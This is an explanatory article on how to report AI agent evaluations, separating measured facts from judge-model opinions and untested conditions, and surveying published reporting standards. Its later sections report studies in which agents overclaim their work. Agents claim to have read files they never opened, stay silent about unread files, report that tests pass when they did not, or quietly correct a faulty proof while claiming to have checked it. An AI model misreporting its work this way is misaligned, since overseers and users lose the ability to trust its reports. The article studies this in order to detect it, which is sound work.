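# Reporting standards for agent evaluations: separating measured facts, model opinion and what was not tested

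## The kinds of statement in a report on an agent system

An agent system is one or more language models that act through tools in repeated steps, together with the software and people around them. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. If a developer connects it to a command line, file editor or web browser and feeds the output of each action back to it, the model can use that output to choose its next action, and the loop can run for hours. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products of this kind. To be included, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, write to a computer as well as converse, and follow instructions that don't specify every step. Many runs involve far more than three tool calls. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026)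 describes agents that take thousands of actions and process millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory, rules for retrying after a failure, and any subagents that handle part of a task. An "evaluation harness" is the separate infrastructure that sets up, runs and grades a test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together, so a score applies to the combination.

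A run should leave a trace (also called a log, transcript or trajectory), which is the stored record of every message, tool call and tool output. Most people who act on the work never open the trace. They read a final report on the system's work and results, which a person or an agent may have written. A claim is one checkable statement in that report, and an overclaim is a statement of more work or success than the trace supports. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked", a claim that is true only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

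A short program can look up a reservation, but it can't decide whether code is readable or an answer is helpful. For such questions, evaluators often ask another language model, called the judge, to read the work and give a verdict. To test the judge, they compare its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts that they treat as correct and that usually come from an expert.

### Why readers rarely see the runs

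Traces go unread partly because they are long, and few people will read a million tokens before approving a piece of software. Kirgis and colleagues, who want evaluators to study traces routinely, also blame incentives, because reading traces well takes time and money and evaluators face few consequences for skipping it. Developers have reasons to keep traces private, since publishing them can leak test questions into the training data of later models, expose trade secrets or reveal personal details. Some public leaderboards for coding agents have nonetheless begun to release traces alongside scores.

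Buyers of commercial agents see even less. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 240 safety-related entries, eight for each of 30 products, and found nothing for 135 of them. Only four products came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The annotators ran no tests of their own, so these counts measure what developers disclosed, and a developer may have tested extensively without publishing any of it.

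Readers can't detect a contradictory answer key from the score alone, and faulty tasks can lower the score substantially. Kirgis and colleagues studied traces from 13 models on the airline part of τ-Bench, where an agent plays a customer-service clerk and another model plays the customer. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an answer key that contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Removing those tasks raised the average chance of solving a task on all five of five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that increase comes from the method, because the search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and dropping such tasks from any test raises the average.

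### An invented example

In an invented example, one engineer works with a planning agent and three coding agents to write 40 GPU kernels, which are small programs for a graphics processor (GPU), on a machine that has no GPU. All 40 compile into machine instructions. The output of 36 matches a trusted reference when they run in an emulator, a program that imitates a GPU on an ordinary processor (CPU). The engineer had to rewrite 4 of those 36 before they matched. A judge rates 30 of the 40 ready for use. A performance model, which is a calculation and not a language model, projects a 2.1-fold speed-up.

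### Five kinds of statement

A final report on this project can contain five kinds of statement. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what would prove each one wrong.

| Kind of statement | Question | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration provenance | Which person, agent, model and harness produced this part? | A trace or file history in which someone else, or another model, made the change |
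| Deterministic check | Does the work satisfy this fixed rule? | A rerun of the same check on the same files with a different verdict |
| Model judgement | What verdict did this judge give, and does it deserve trust? | A stored output with a different verdict, or reference labels that disagree with the judge |
| Measured result | How much, how often or how fast, under these conditions? | A repeat under the same conditions that lands well outside the stated uncertainty |
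| Unmeasured limitation | On what does the claim depend that nobody has tried? | A run in the trace that did try it |

Collaboration provenance is the record of which person, agent, model and harness produced each part of the work. It matters for planning as well as credit, because someone who reads that agents wrote a kernel will expect agents to write the next one and will plan staff and deadlines accordingly. The four kernels that the engineer rewrote pass the same comparison as the other 32, so a reader can't correct that expectation from the test results alone.

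A deterministic check is a test whose verdict follows from a fixed rule, with no model or person judging. Examples are checking whether code compiles and comparing outputs, once someone has fixed the inputs and the largest difference that still counts as a match. Anyone with the files can repeat such a check, but the verdict shows only whether the rule was met. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic may be generous to its own model here, but either way it was accurate to report that the model failed the check. A claim that it failed the customer would have needed a separate argument.

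A model judgement is a verdict or score from a language model asked to assess work. A report can state as fact that the judge rated 30 of 40 kernels ready, because the judge's stored output confirms it, but a reader should want reference labels before believing that those 30 kernels are ready. Anthropic lists flexibility and the ability to handle open-ended tasks among the strengths of model-based grading, but warns that such graders can give different answers on different occasions and that evaluators need to calibrate them against human judgement.

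A measured result is a quantity obtained by running the system under stated conditions and reported with its uncertainty. The 2.1-fold speed-up isn't one, because nobody ran the kernels on a GPU. The count of 36 has no sampling error as a statement about these 40 kernels, because each one was checked. If a reader takes it to mean that the same agent system will get 90% of the next batch right, it becomes an estimate that needs a margin of error, since it comes from a single project and also reflects the engineer's repairs.

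An unmeasured limitation is a capability or condition that a claim depends on but no run has tested, such as speed on a physical GPU. Writers probably omit these more easily than anything else, because a test that nobody ran leaves no line in the trace. A blank in a final report could mean either that a test found no fault or that there was no test. Staufer and colleagues dealt with a related ambiguity by having their annotators write "None found" where they could find no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that the thing didn't exist.

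### How older professions keep them apart

Standards for AI evaluations are recent, but testing laboratories and intelligence agencies have drawn most of these lines for years.

ISO/IEC 17025:2017 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Under its clause 7.8.7, only staff whom the laboratory has authorised may release an opinion. The laboratory must document the basis for the opinion and clearly mark it as an opinion in the report. *The Assessment and Accreditation of Opinions and Interpretations using EN ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), guidance from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, defines an opinion as what results when a qualified person uses professional judgement to extend a test result beyond its scope. UKAS (2022), the United Kingdom's accreditation service, adds that readers must be able to trace the opinion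 through the laboratory's records to the people who formed it and to the raw data.

A pass or fail against a specification is a "statement of conformity", which clause 7.8.6 treats separately. According to *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) from ILAC, the global association of accreditation bodies, the laboratory must identify which results the statement covers, the specification, and the decision rule, which sets out how the verdict accounts for measurement uncertainty. European Accreditation doesn't count such a statement as an opinion, because it follows from the limits and the rule alone. In one of its examples, a laboratory compares the nitrogen and microbial activity in a soil sample with tabulated values for a crop and reports a pass. The same report adds that the field can probably support the crop for another two years before it needs fertiliser. The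 pass is a statement of conformity, but the forecast is an opinion that the laboratory has to justify on other grounds.

The decision rule belongs in the report. In another of European Accreditation's examples, a metal bar may contain at most 32% cobalt, and the laboratory finds 34%. The bar passes because the rule agreed with the customer allows three percentage points above the limit. The pass is correct, but a reader who doesn't know the rule will misunderstand it.

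Many such verdicts are based on a measured value. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) stresses that this value is only an estimate of the true one. Suppose a product must be stored at or below 4.0 °C. If a laboratory passes a reading of exactly 4.0 °C, there is a 50% risk that the true temperature is too high. The laboratory can cut that risk to at most 2.5% by passing only readings at or below 4.0 °C minus the margin of error at 95% coverage. If it reports only "pass", readers can't tell what the reading was or how large the risk is.

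Clause 7.8.2.1 also requires every test report to state that the results relate only to the items tested. European Accreditation's *Question on Reporting* says that a laboratory can't print the product's serial number instead. It also can't omit the statement even if the customer agrees in writing, because later users also need to know that the results don't extend to other items. In an example from the guidance on opinions, a laboratory tests the strength of one bolt and then offers the opinion that the factory's production is well controlled. European Accreditation rejects that opinion because the laboratory knows nothing about the factory.

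Laboratory reporting rules also require some record of where data came from. The *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk*, a one-page summary of the reporting clauses from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists requirements to identify measurements that came from an outside provider and to mark any data that the customer supplied.

Intelligence analysts work in conditions closer to those of an agent evaluation, because their readers often can't inspect the underlying material. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, which applies across the US intelligence agencies. Under it, analysts should clearly distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion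 based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the information, analysts should state it openly and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change the judgement. The projected speed-up in the kernel project should be reported this way, because it rests on assumptions about how the kernels will behave on a chip that nobody has used.

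These rules fit agent systems imperfectly. A laboratory authorises a person to give opinions based on their qualifications, training and past work, but a language model has no comparable record unless someone builds one by testing it. The statement about items tested is a general warning that doesn't name the specific condition nobody tried; ODNI's rule on assumptions is closer to an unmeasured limitation. Because all of these are rules rather than experiments, they show only that two professions thought the distinctions worth enforcing, not that readers make better decisions because of them.

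### The summary that merges them

Suppose that the engineer's manager, who has to decide whether to ship the kernels, receives one line: "36 of 40 kernels work, 2.1 times faster, built by agents". Both figures come straight from the project. A corrected summary would still have to be longer, because this one leaves the manager with at least these questions:

- Does "work" mean that the kernels compile, that their output matches a reference, or that somebody judged them fit for use?
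- On what machine and with which inputs did anyone run them, and how close did the output have to be?
- What is wrong with the other four, and does any other software need them?
- Faster than what, across which kernels, and did anyone time them?
- Which agents, with which models and which harness, and how much did a person write or repair?
- Has anyone reviewed the code? If the reviewer was a model, how often do experts agree with it?
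- Would the same agent system do as well on another 40 kernels?
- Which conditions of real use has nobody tested?

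## What published reporting standards require

The manager could reasonably ask for a report that follows a published standard. Several exist, and the right one depends on what the writer is reporting: a new benchmark, a model's dangerous capabilities, an outside audit, a comparison of published scores, a single run, or a system that acts on live services. None is meant for a project like the 40 kernels, in which a person and several agents share the work and nobody has run the most important test.

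### Standards for different reports

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For people who publish one, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, the faults that other researchers had found in them, and their own experience of building such tests. Two parts of the checklist concern the test itself: whether only an agent with the relevant skill can solve a task, and whether a pass means that the agent really solved it. The remaining part has 13 items on reporting:

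- **R.1 to R.4:** publish the tasks and the evaluation harness, guard against test questions leaking into training data, and plan to update the tasks.
- **R.5 and R.6:** explain how the score relates to the skill of interest, and state whether it describes a model or a whole agent framework.
- **R.7 to R.9:** describe efforts to find and correct flaws, and estimate in words and in numbers how much the remaining flaws matter.
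- **R.10 to R.13:** give the statistical uncertainty, advise readers on interpreting scores from a flawed test, and add comparison scores from a non-AI baseline (such as a human expert) and from a trivial agent.

On the airline part of τ-Bench, a trivial agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. The trivial agent could pass because some simulated customers ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, and the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. A reader who saw only the 35% would not know that an agent that did nothing scored higher.

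Item R.9 takes some arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with a model report for BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. Suppose that a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong and that an agent's measured success rate is *p*. Their estimate of the true rate is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

The first term counts passes against sound reference answers. The second counts failures against wrong reference answers, assuming the agent was right each time. In the example, *e* is 11.65%, so a measured 60% becomes 57.7%. With 500 tasks, the 95% interval is about 53% to 62%.

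The assumption behind the second term is too generous, as the same example shows. It includes an agent that does nothing and scores 0%. The formula would raise that score to 11.65%, although an empty reply is still incorrect when the answer key is wrong. A writer who uses this correction should state the assumption next to the result.

Developers of the most capable models also publish model reports, often under the name "system cards", in which they use test results to argue that a model is or isn't dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a standard for the benchmark results in those reports that bear on chemical and biological misuse. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has six groups of questions:

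- which threat the test is relevant to, and what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
- how many questions the test has, and how people or models graded the answers;
- which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards switched on, and how they tried to get its best performance;
- how well it did, over how many runs and with what uncertainty;
- how people did on the same test, or why that comparison wasn't feasible;
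- what the developer concluded, what would have falsified the conclusion, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

Reviewers can also use STREAM as a scoring rubric, with a minimum and a full-credit level. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other fields, such as cybersecurity, and most of its questions do make sense for any test. If a detail could help an attacker, STREAM lets the developer leave it out of the public report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. The same arrangement might work for traces that a company won't publish.

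*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives outside auditors a reporting template based on 25 earlier works and 10 interviews. The template requires them to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They must also report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They can include all of this in an existing report instead of writing a separate document.

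Someone comparing published scores, by contrast, has to work with reports that already exist. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that fills in a 28-field record, mostly by extracting information from existing databases. The tool traces each score to a specific benchmark, subset and metric. It then flags missing settings, thin documentation, scores that only one party has reported, and scores from tests with different set-ups. For agent benchmarks, the settings needed for a rerun are the harness, the evaluation plan, the evaluation limits, the maximum output length, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

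For a single run, the most detailed list comes from Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had found two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on the same coding benchmark, and after an afternoon's reading they still couldn't tell which to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and one of those harnesses had since changed version. Their remedy is a manifest, a small file that the harness can write automatically after each run. It has five fields:

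| Field | What the writer records |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, subset, number of tasks and version of the grader |
| Harness | Name and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and test environment |
| Inference | Model, sampling settings, attempts per task and date of the run |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and dollars |
| Failures | Counts by category, such as refusals, loops and time-outs |

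The date matters because a provider can change the model without changing its name. Similarly, Moghadasi and Ghaderi give full credit for the test environment only if the paper specifies it by a digest, an identifier calculated from the environment's contents, because a tag such as "latest" can later point to different software.

Zhu and Cai's preprint *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) covers agents with access to real systems, such as a bank account, whereas benchmarks usually run on copies that testers can reset. Zhu and Cai attribute every result to a combination of model, harness, environment and "delegator", the person or institution that gave the system its goal and authority. Their minimum standard separates four outcomes: attempted, technically completed, policy-compliant and externally verified. For example, an agent that has to refund a ticket has attempted the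 refund once it calls the payment tool. The call may go through without an error even though the fare rules forbid a refund, and only the bank's records can confirm that the money moved. Zhu and Cai call an outcome verifiable only if evidence other than the model's own report can confirm it.

### How they handle the five kinds of statement

| Standard | Collaboration provenance | Deterministic checks | Model judgements | Measured results | Unmeasured limitations |
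|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Agentic Benchmark Checklist (R items) | Model or agent framework | Published evaluation harness | None; covered in another part | Uncertainty, human and trivial baselines | Known flaws in the test |
| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM | Exact model version | Question type and scoring method | Judge model, its process, any comparison with people | Runs, uncertainty, baselines | Reason for a missing human baseline |
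| Staufer and colleagues, Audit Cards | The auditors | General description of method | General description of method | General description of method | Assumptions and limitations |
| Reuel and colleagues, Evaluation Cards | Who published the score | Metric and scoring rule | Judge settings | Score and run settings | Known limitations of the benchmark |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi, run manifest | One model and harness per run | Grader version | No separate field | Score, cost and failure counts, without uncertainty | None |
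| Zhu and Cai, world-acting systems | Model, harness, environment, delegator | Completion separate from compliance | Checks outside the model's account | Results tied to a named configuration | Usual blind spots of each type of evidence |

Most of these standards leave out two kinds of statement, collaboration provenance and unmeasured limitations.

The terms these standards use can hide their failure to record who produced each part of the work. The "provenance" signal in Evaluation Cards records whether the developer or an outsider published a score, and the "who" in Audit Cards is the auditor. The run manifest identifies the model and harness precisely, but it has no place for a person's edits or for subagents that use different models. An engineer could fill it in perfectly and never mention the four kernels she rewrote. Zhu and Cai do separate people from software, but they focus on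 who had the authority to act, which doesn't show who wrote a particular file. ISO/IEC 17025 does at least require testing laboratories to mark data that came from the customer.

The standards cover untested conditions a little more thoroughly. Audit Cards has the broadest requirement, which covers assumptions and limitations throughout the audit. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers known flaws in the test, such as wrong answer keys, but a sound test can still omit a condition that matters to the reader. None of its items R.1 to R.13 would require the kernel team to report that nobody ran the code on a GPU.

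The checklist by Zhu and colleagues requires evidence of a judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. Writers can easily miss this requirement if they work through only the R items, because it appears under the validity of the test (item O.c.1). STREAM covers judges in the report itself. One of its questions is whether the report states "whether the autograder was compared to human graders" or to other automatic graders. A report can satisfy this by saying that no comparison was made, which would be valuable to a reader about to rely on the judge's 30 approvals.

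The kernel project should probably combine the three standards. The manifest should accompany each run, and STREAM's questions about graders and uncertainty apply to the judge and any later timing tests. The assumptions and limitations from Audit Cards would cover the missing GPU and the performance model. The team would still need its own record of which person or agent wrote each kernel. A team adopting only one standard should probably choose the manifest, since software can fill it in during the run and nobody can reliably reconstruct those details a year later.

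### How far practice follows

Zhu and colleagues scored ten well-known agent benchmarks against their checklist, and none satisfied every reporting item. The benchmarks did well on openness and worse on disclosures that might make a score look less impressive. All ten had at least some public tasks and an explanation of what they measured, and nine had a public evaluation harness. Six had published results for a human or other non-AI baseline. Three either had a numerical estimate of the effect of their flaws or had no flaws to estimate. Only MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, had published statistical uncertainty, and only GAIA, a test of general assistants, had published results for anything like a trivial agent (a search engine).

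Reports on the leading models had similar gaps. Staufer and colleagues used the Audit Cards template to score 20 reports, published between October 2023 and February 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each component. The average score was 0.86. Writers were fairly open about limitations in general (1.30) but much less so about their assumptions (0.56) or the auditors' access and resources (0.35). Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing on how auditors were selected and paid, and the average for that component was 0.15. Reporting quality varied widely even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. These reports are old for this field, and current ones may be better or worse.

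The most direct evidence on agents comes from Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who applied their five fields to the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are static, meaning the model answers without acting on anything. One auditor scored each field 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores. The mean was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the static ones. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models or identified its test environment by a digest.

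Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores show that the harness field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, raised the agent papers' mean, although they suggest it lowered it. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness and would have had an overall mean of only 0.36 without it.

Agent papers probably do disclose less, but there are good reasons not to lean on the exact numbers:

- The auditor scored cost inconsistently. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the coding benchmark SWE-bench got zero for the same kind of information. Scoring MBPP as strictly would lower the static mean to about 0.59.
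- One agent paper, AgentBench, did give the number of calls to the model. The auditor considered half a mark for this before settling on zero.
- For two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the web version failed to load, and the auditor relied on the abstract and the code repository. MLE-bench scored 0.30 as a result, although Zhu and colleagues credited it with 12 of their 13 reporting items and cited sections of the full paper as evidence. The two lists ask for different things, but it's hard to believe that this explains the whole difference.

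Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge most of this. They call the audit a pilot and recommend a second auditor, who they expect could legitimately change two or three of the individual scores. With only eight agent papers, that could shift the mean noticeably.

Reuel and colleagues examined a much larger set of 101,843 results (the figure in their abstract; the body of the paper gives 101,955), covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of the combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and the evaluation plan and limits were missing from every combination that involved an agent benchmark. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied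 none.

The median benchmark had three of its 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). The tool takes much of its documentation from automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark may look almost undocumented because it had no card. Reuel and colleagues regard the gaps as properties of the public record, and for many leaderboards that must be right. But if a paper gives the temperature in an appendix and the database never picked it up, the tool will count it as missing. When a field is empty in every agent record, it also seems more likely that the databases don't collect it than that every evaluator failed to report it.

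Their finding about independent confirmation depends less on how many fields the databases collect. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. But a reader with one score from one source usually can't find out whether anyone else would get the same number.

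### Why disclosure doesn't make a result correct

All of these surveys scored whether a report contains certain information. Only Zhu and colleagues also scored the tests themselves, and they found that seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in the tasks or their set-up and seven had faults in the grading. Under the scoring rules for Audit Cards, a report gets full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed it and explains why. Similarly, a perfect score from Moghadasi and Ghaderi means that a competent reader could try to repeat the run. The run might still have used the wrong benchmark for the question, or a model that had seen the answers in training, and repeating it would reproduce the mistake.

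KernelBench, which tests whether models can write GPU kernels, earned credit on the checklist for describing efforts to catch flaws and estimating the effect of those flaws. But when Zhu and colleagues ran additional tests on a published set of generated kernels, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points, because its test inputs varied too little.

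Disclosing how a judge performed has the same limit. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, one question asks how long it takes to walk from one university to another and then drive to the airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer that added up to 53, even though the paper that introduced WebArena had reported an evaluation of the judge's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues leave it unclear whether that evaluation was adequate. They credit WebArena for it in their item-by-item scores but write in their main text that the benchmark hadn't validated the judge.

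Poor disclosure is not evidence of poor work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that a paper scoring 0.20 may describe a careful experiment but leave out the details. They found omissions in the twelve papers but no false statements. However, their method could have caught few false statements, because they compared the papers with public repositories and ran nothing themselves.

Disclosure lets other people find mistakes. Zhu and colleagues assessed only open-source benchmarks in detail, so they had the tasks and grading code they needed to discover that empty replies pass many of the airline tasks. If the kernel team publishes the emulator's test inputs and the largest difference that counted as a match, readers who doubt the 36 passes can try other inputs.

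## Checking an agent's account of its own work

Much of the text in a final report starts as an agent's closing message. In the kernel project, each coding agent summarises its work for the planning agent, which then writes a summary for the engineer. She may paste parts of that into the report.

A model generates the closing message, which may not match the trace. It can write "all tests pass" after the tests failed, or without running any. The message is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did, though it does show what the agent claimed. In *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for security holes, the checker can't accept an excerpt from a final report as proof that the excerpt is true. It has to find support elsewhere in the record.

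### From a message to a list of verdicts

To check an account, a reviewer splits it into claims, finds the part of the trace relevant to each one, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

The list of claims should be final before anyone looks at the evidence. Otherwise a reviewer who finds a tool output that refutes a claim may drop the claim or soften its wording. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests agents on financial requests, gives its auditing agent a fixed list and forbids it from merging, deleting or rewriting any claim.

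The reviewer needs the original tool call and its output, because the agent's later description of them is just another claim. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), software compares exact claims, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the stored value. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the rest of the agent's account can't affect its judgment. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) applies fixed rules, including one that every number in a claim must appear in the passage it cites. This catches invented figures but can miss a real figure attached to the wrong thing. For example, if a log records that 40 kernels compiled, the claim that 40 kernels match the reference would satisfy the rule.

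The trace isn't enough to check every claim. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes between conditions that can be checked using recorded tool calls and those that someone has to check in the delivered work. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that tests the claims in agent-written papers by rerunning the code.

Missing evidence in a trace can contradict a claim or leave it unresolved. If a complete trace contains no call to an email tool, it contradicts the agent's claim that it emailed a report. But if an agent claims that a program never crashes and nobody tested it for long, the claim is unresolved and may well be true. AgenticFinBench gives each claim two verdicts, one on whether the trace supports it and one on whether it is true. If an agent guesses a share price correctly without looking it up, its claim is true but unsupported by the trace.

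Suppose the planning agent makes four claims in its report: all 40 kernels compile, they match the reference, the agent read every file, and the kernels run 2.1 times faster.

| Claim | Where to look | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 kernels compile | Compiler output for each file | Supported |
| All 40 match the reference | Emulator comparison for each kernel | Contradicted, since 36 match |
| The agent read every file | Tool outputs that contain the files' text | Contradicted if any file's text is missing |
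| The kernels run 2.1 times faster | A timing on a GPU | Unresolved, since the trace contains only a projection |

Outsiders often can't check an agent's account of its own work. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

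### Claims to have read everything

Whether an agent opened a file is one of the easiest claims to check against a trace. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test around it called OverclaimBench. It has five tasks, each with a folder of files to review and a one-page brief to write:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files);
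- a review of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files);
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files);
- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files);
- a work plan for a software team, based on its backlog (519 files).

Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects across the five folders, such as a disabled fraud alarm. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to exaggerate. Each folder fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models, so a lack of room can't explain why those models skipped files.

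They ran these eight models in their makers' command-line tools and four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. That left 1,140 runs.

The study keeps what the agent read separate from what it claimed. A program computes coverage from the trace without using a model. It finds the lines that occur in only one file. A file counts as touched if any of its unique lines appears in a tool output, including a search result or something a subagent read, but not if only its name appears.

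If the agent missed any file, a judge (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) receives the final message, any saved report, and the list of touched and untouched files. It doesn't see the trace. It chooses one of three labels:

- An overclaim states that the agent read files it never opened. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.
- An omission leaves the gap unmentioned without stating anything false about it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.
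- An admission discloses the gap. Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Overclaim | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

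Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those (80.4%), they misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. The rate of misleading reports in incomplete runs ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Counting only false claims would have changed the ranking greatly. For example, xAI's Grok 4.6 made false claims in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in another 54.

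Pooled across tasks, agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file, a ratio of about 1.8. In their discussion, Smyth and colleagues describe this ratio in terms of the chance of missing at least one defect in a run, which is a different quantity.

The false claim probably doesn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because admissions were common on the proofs, where defects were hard to spot. Misses depend on whether the agent read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the lines needed to identify them, and 1.8% otherwise. But an overclaim is still worse for the person receiving the report, because it discourages the second look that an admission would prompt.

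The study counts a file as touched if the agent read even one line of it. Skimming therefore can't explain the 67.9%, but the study also misses a lot of shallow reading. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all, but it read only 57% of the lines. The study doesn't count this as an overclaim. Only 19.3% of all runs covered every line that the program could measure, so the true rate of false claims to have read everything is probably higher than the study's figure.

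Counting the omissions as faults is easier to dispute. A good reviewer may rely on targeted searches, as Smyth and colleagues accept, and a one-page brief has little room to list unopened files. But the agents had been asked about their scope, so they answered poorly by not mentioning those files. A reader who disagrees can ignore the omissions and use the 52.8% figure.

Smyth and colleagues had the judge label each incomplete run eight times, and all eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were between overclaim and omission, which hardly affects the 80.4%. This consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake eight times.

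In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited splitting the work among subagents. Requiring subagents cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. They emphasise that rise, but the overall result looks better for readers, because misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

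These rates come from five file-review tasks that Smyth and colleagues deliberately made demanding, because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. I would expect rates well below 80% on short tasks.

Coverage is also unusually easy to measure, because reading a file shows up in the trace, while thinking carefully about it may not. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs the model approved it and claimed to have checked it line by line. In those runs, the model had silently replaced the faulty step with the correct version when describing it, which a coverage check would have missed.

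### Reports from ordinary coding work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or that went beyond what they established. Of those 162, 100 contained more than one.

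This figure could be too low because it leaves out claims that the annotators couldn't resolve or didn't extract. It also comes from developers who opted into logging on public projects, and may be different for companies with private code.

The 37% is not directly comparable with OverclaimBench's 80%, which covers only runs that were already incomplete. About 55% of all OverclaimBench runs produced a misleading report, but that figure is not directly comparable either, because OverclaimBench covers a single kind of claim on hard tasks, while the 37% covers every kind of claim on whatever developers were doing.

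Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. They took cases that other researchers had labelled as misreporting and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They could classify 339 claims, some in more than one category.

| Category | Share | A case | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|---|
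| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to the wrong place, so the pull request didn't contain it | Which required outcome, under which conditions, the records establish |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when there were 10 | The full count or test output |
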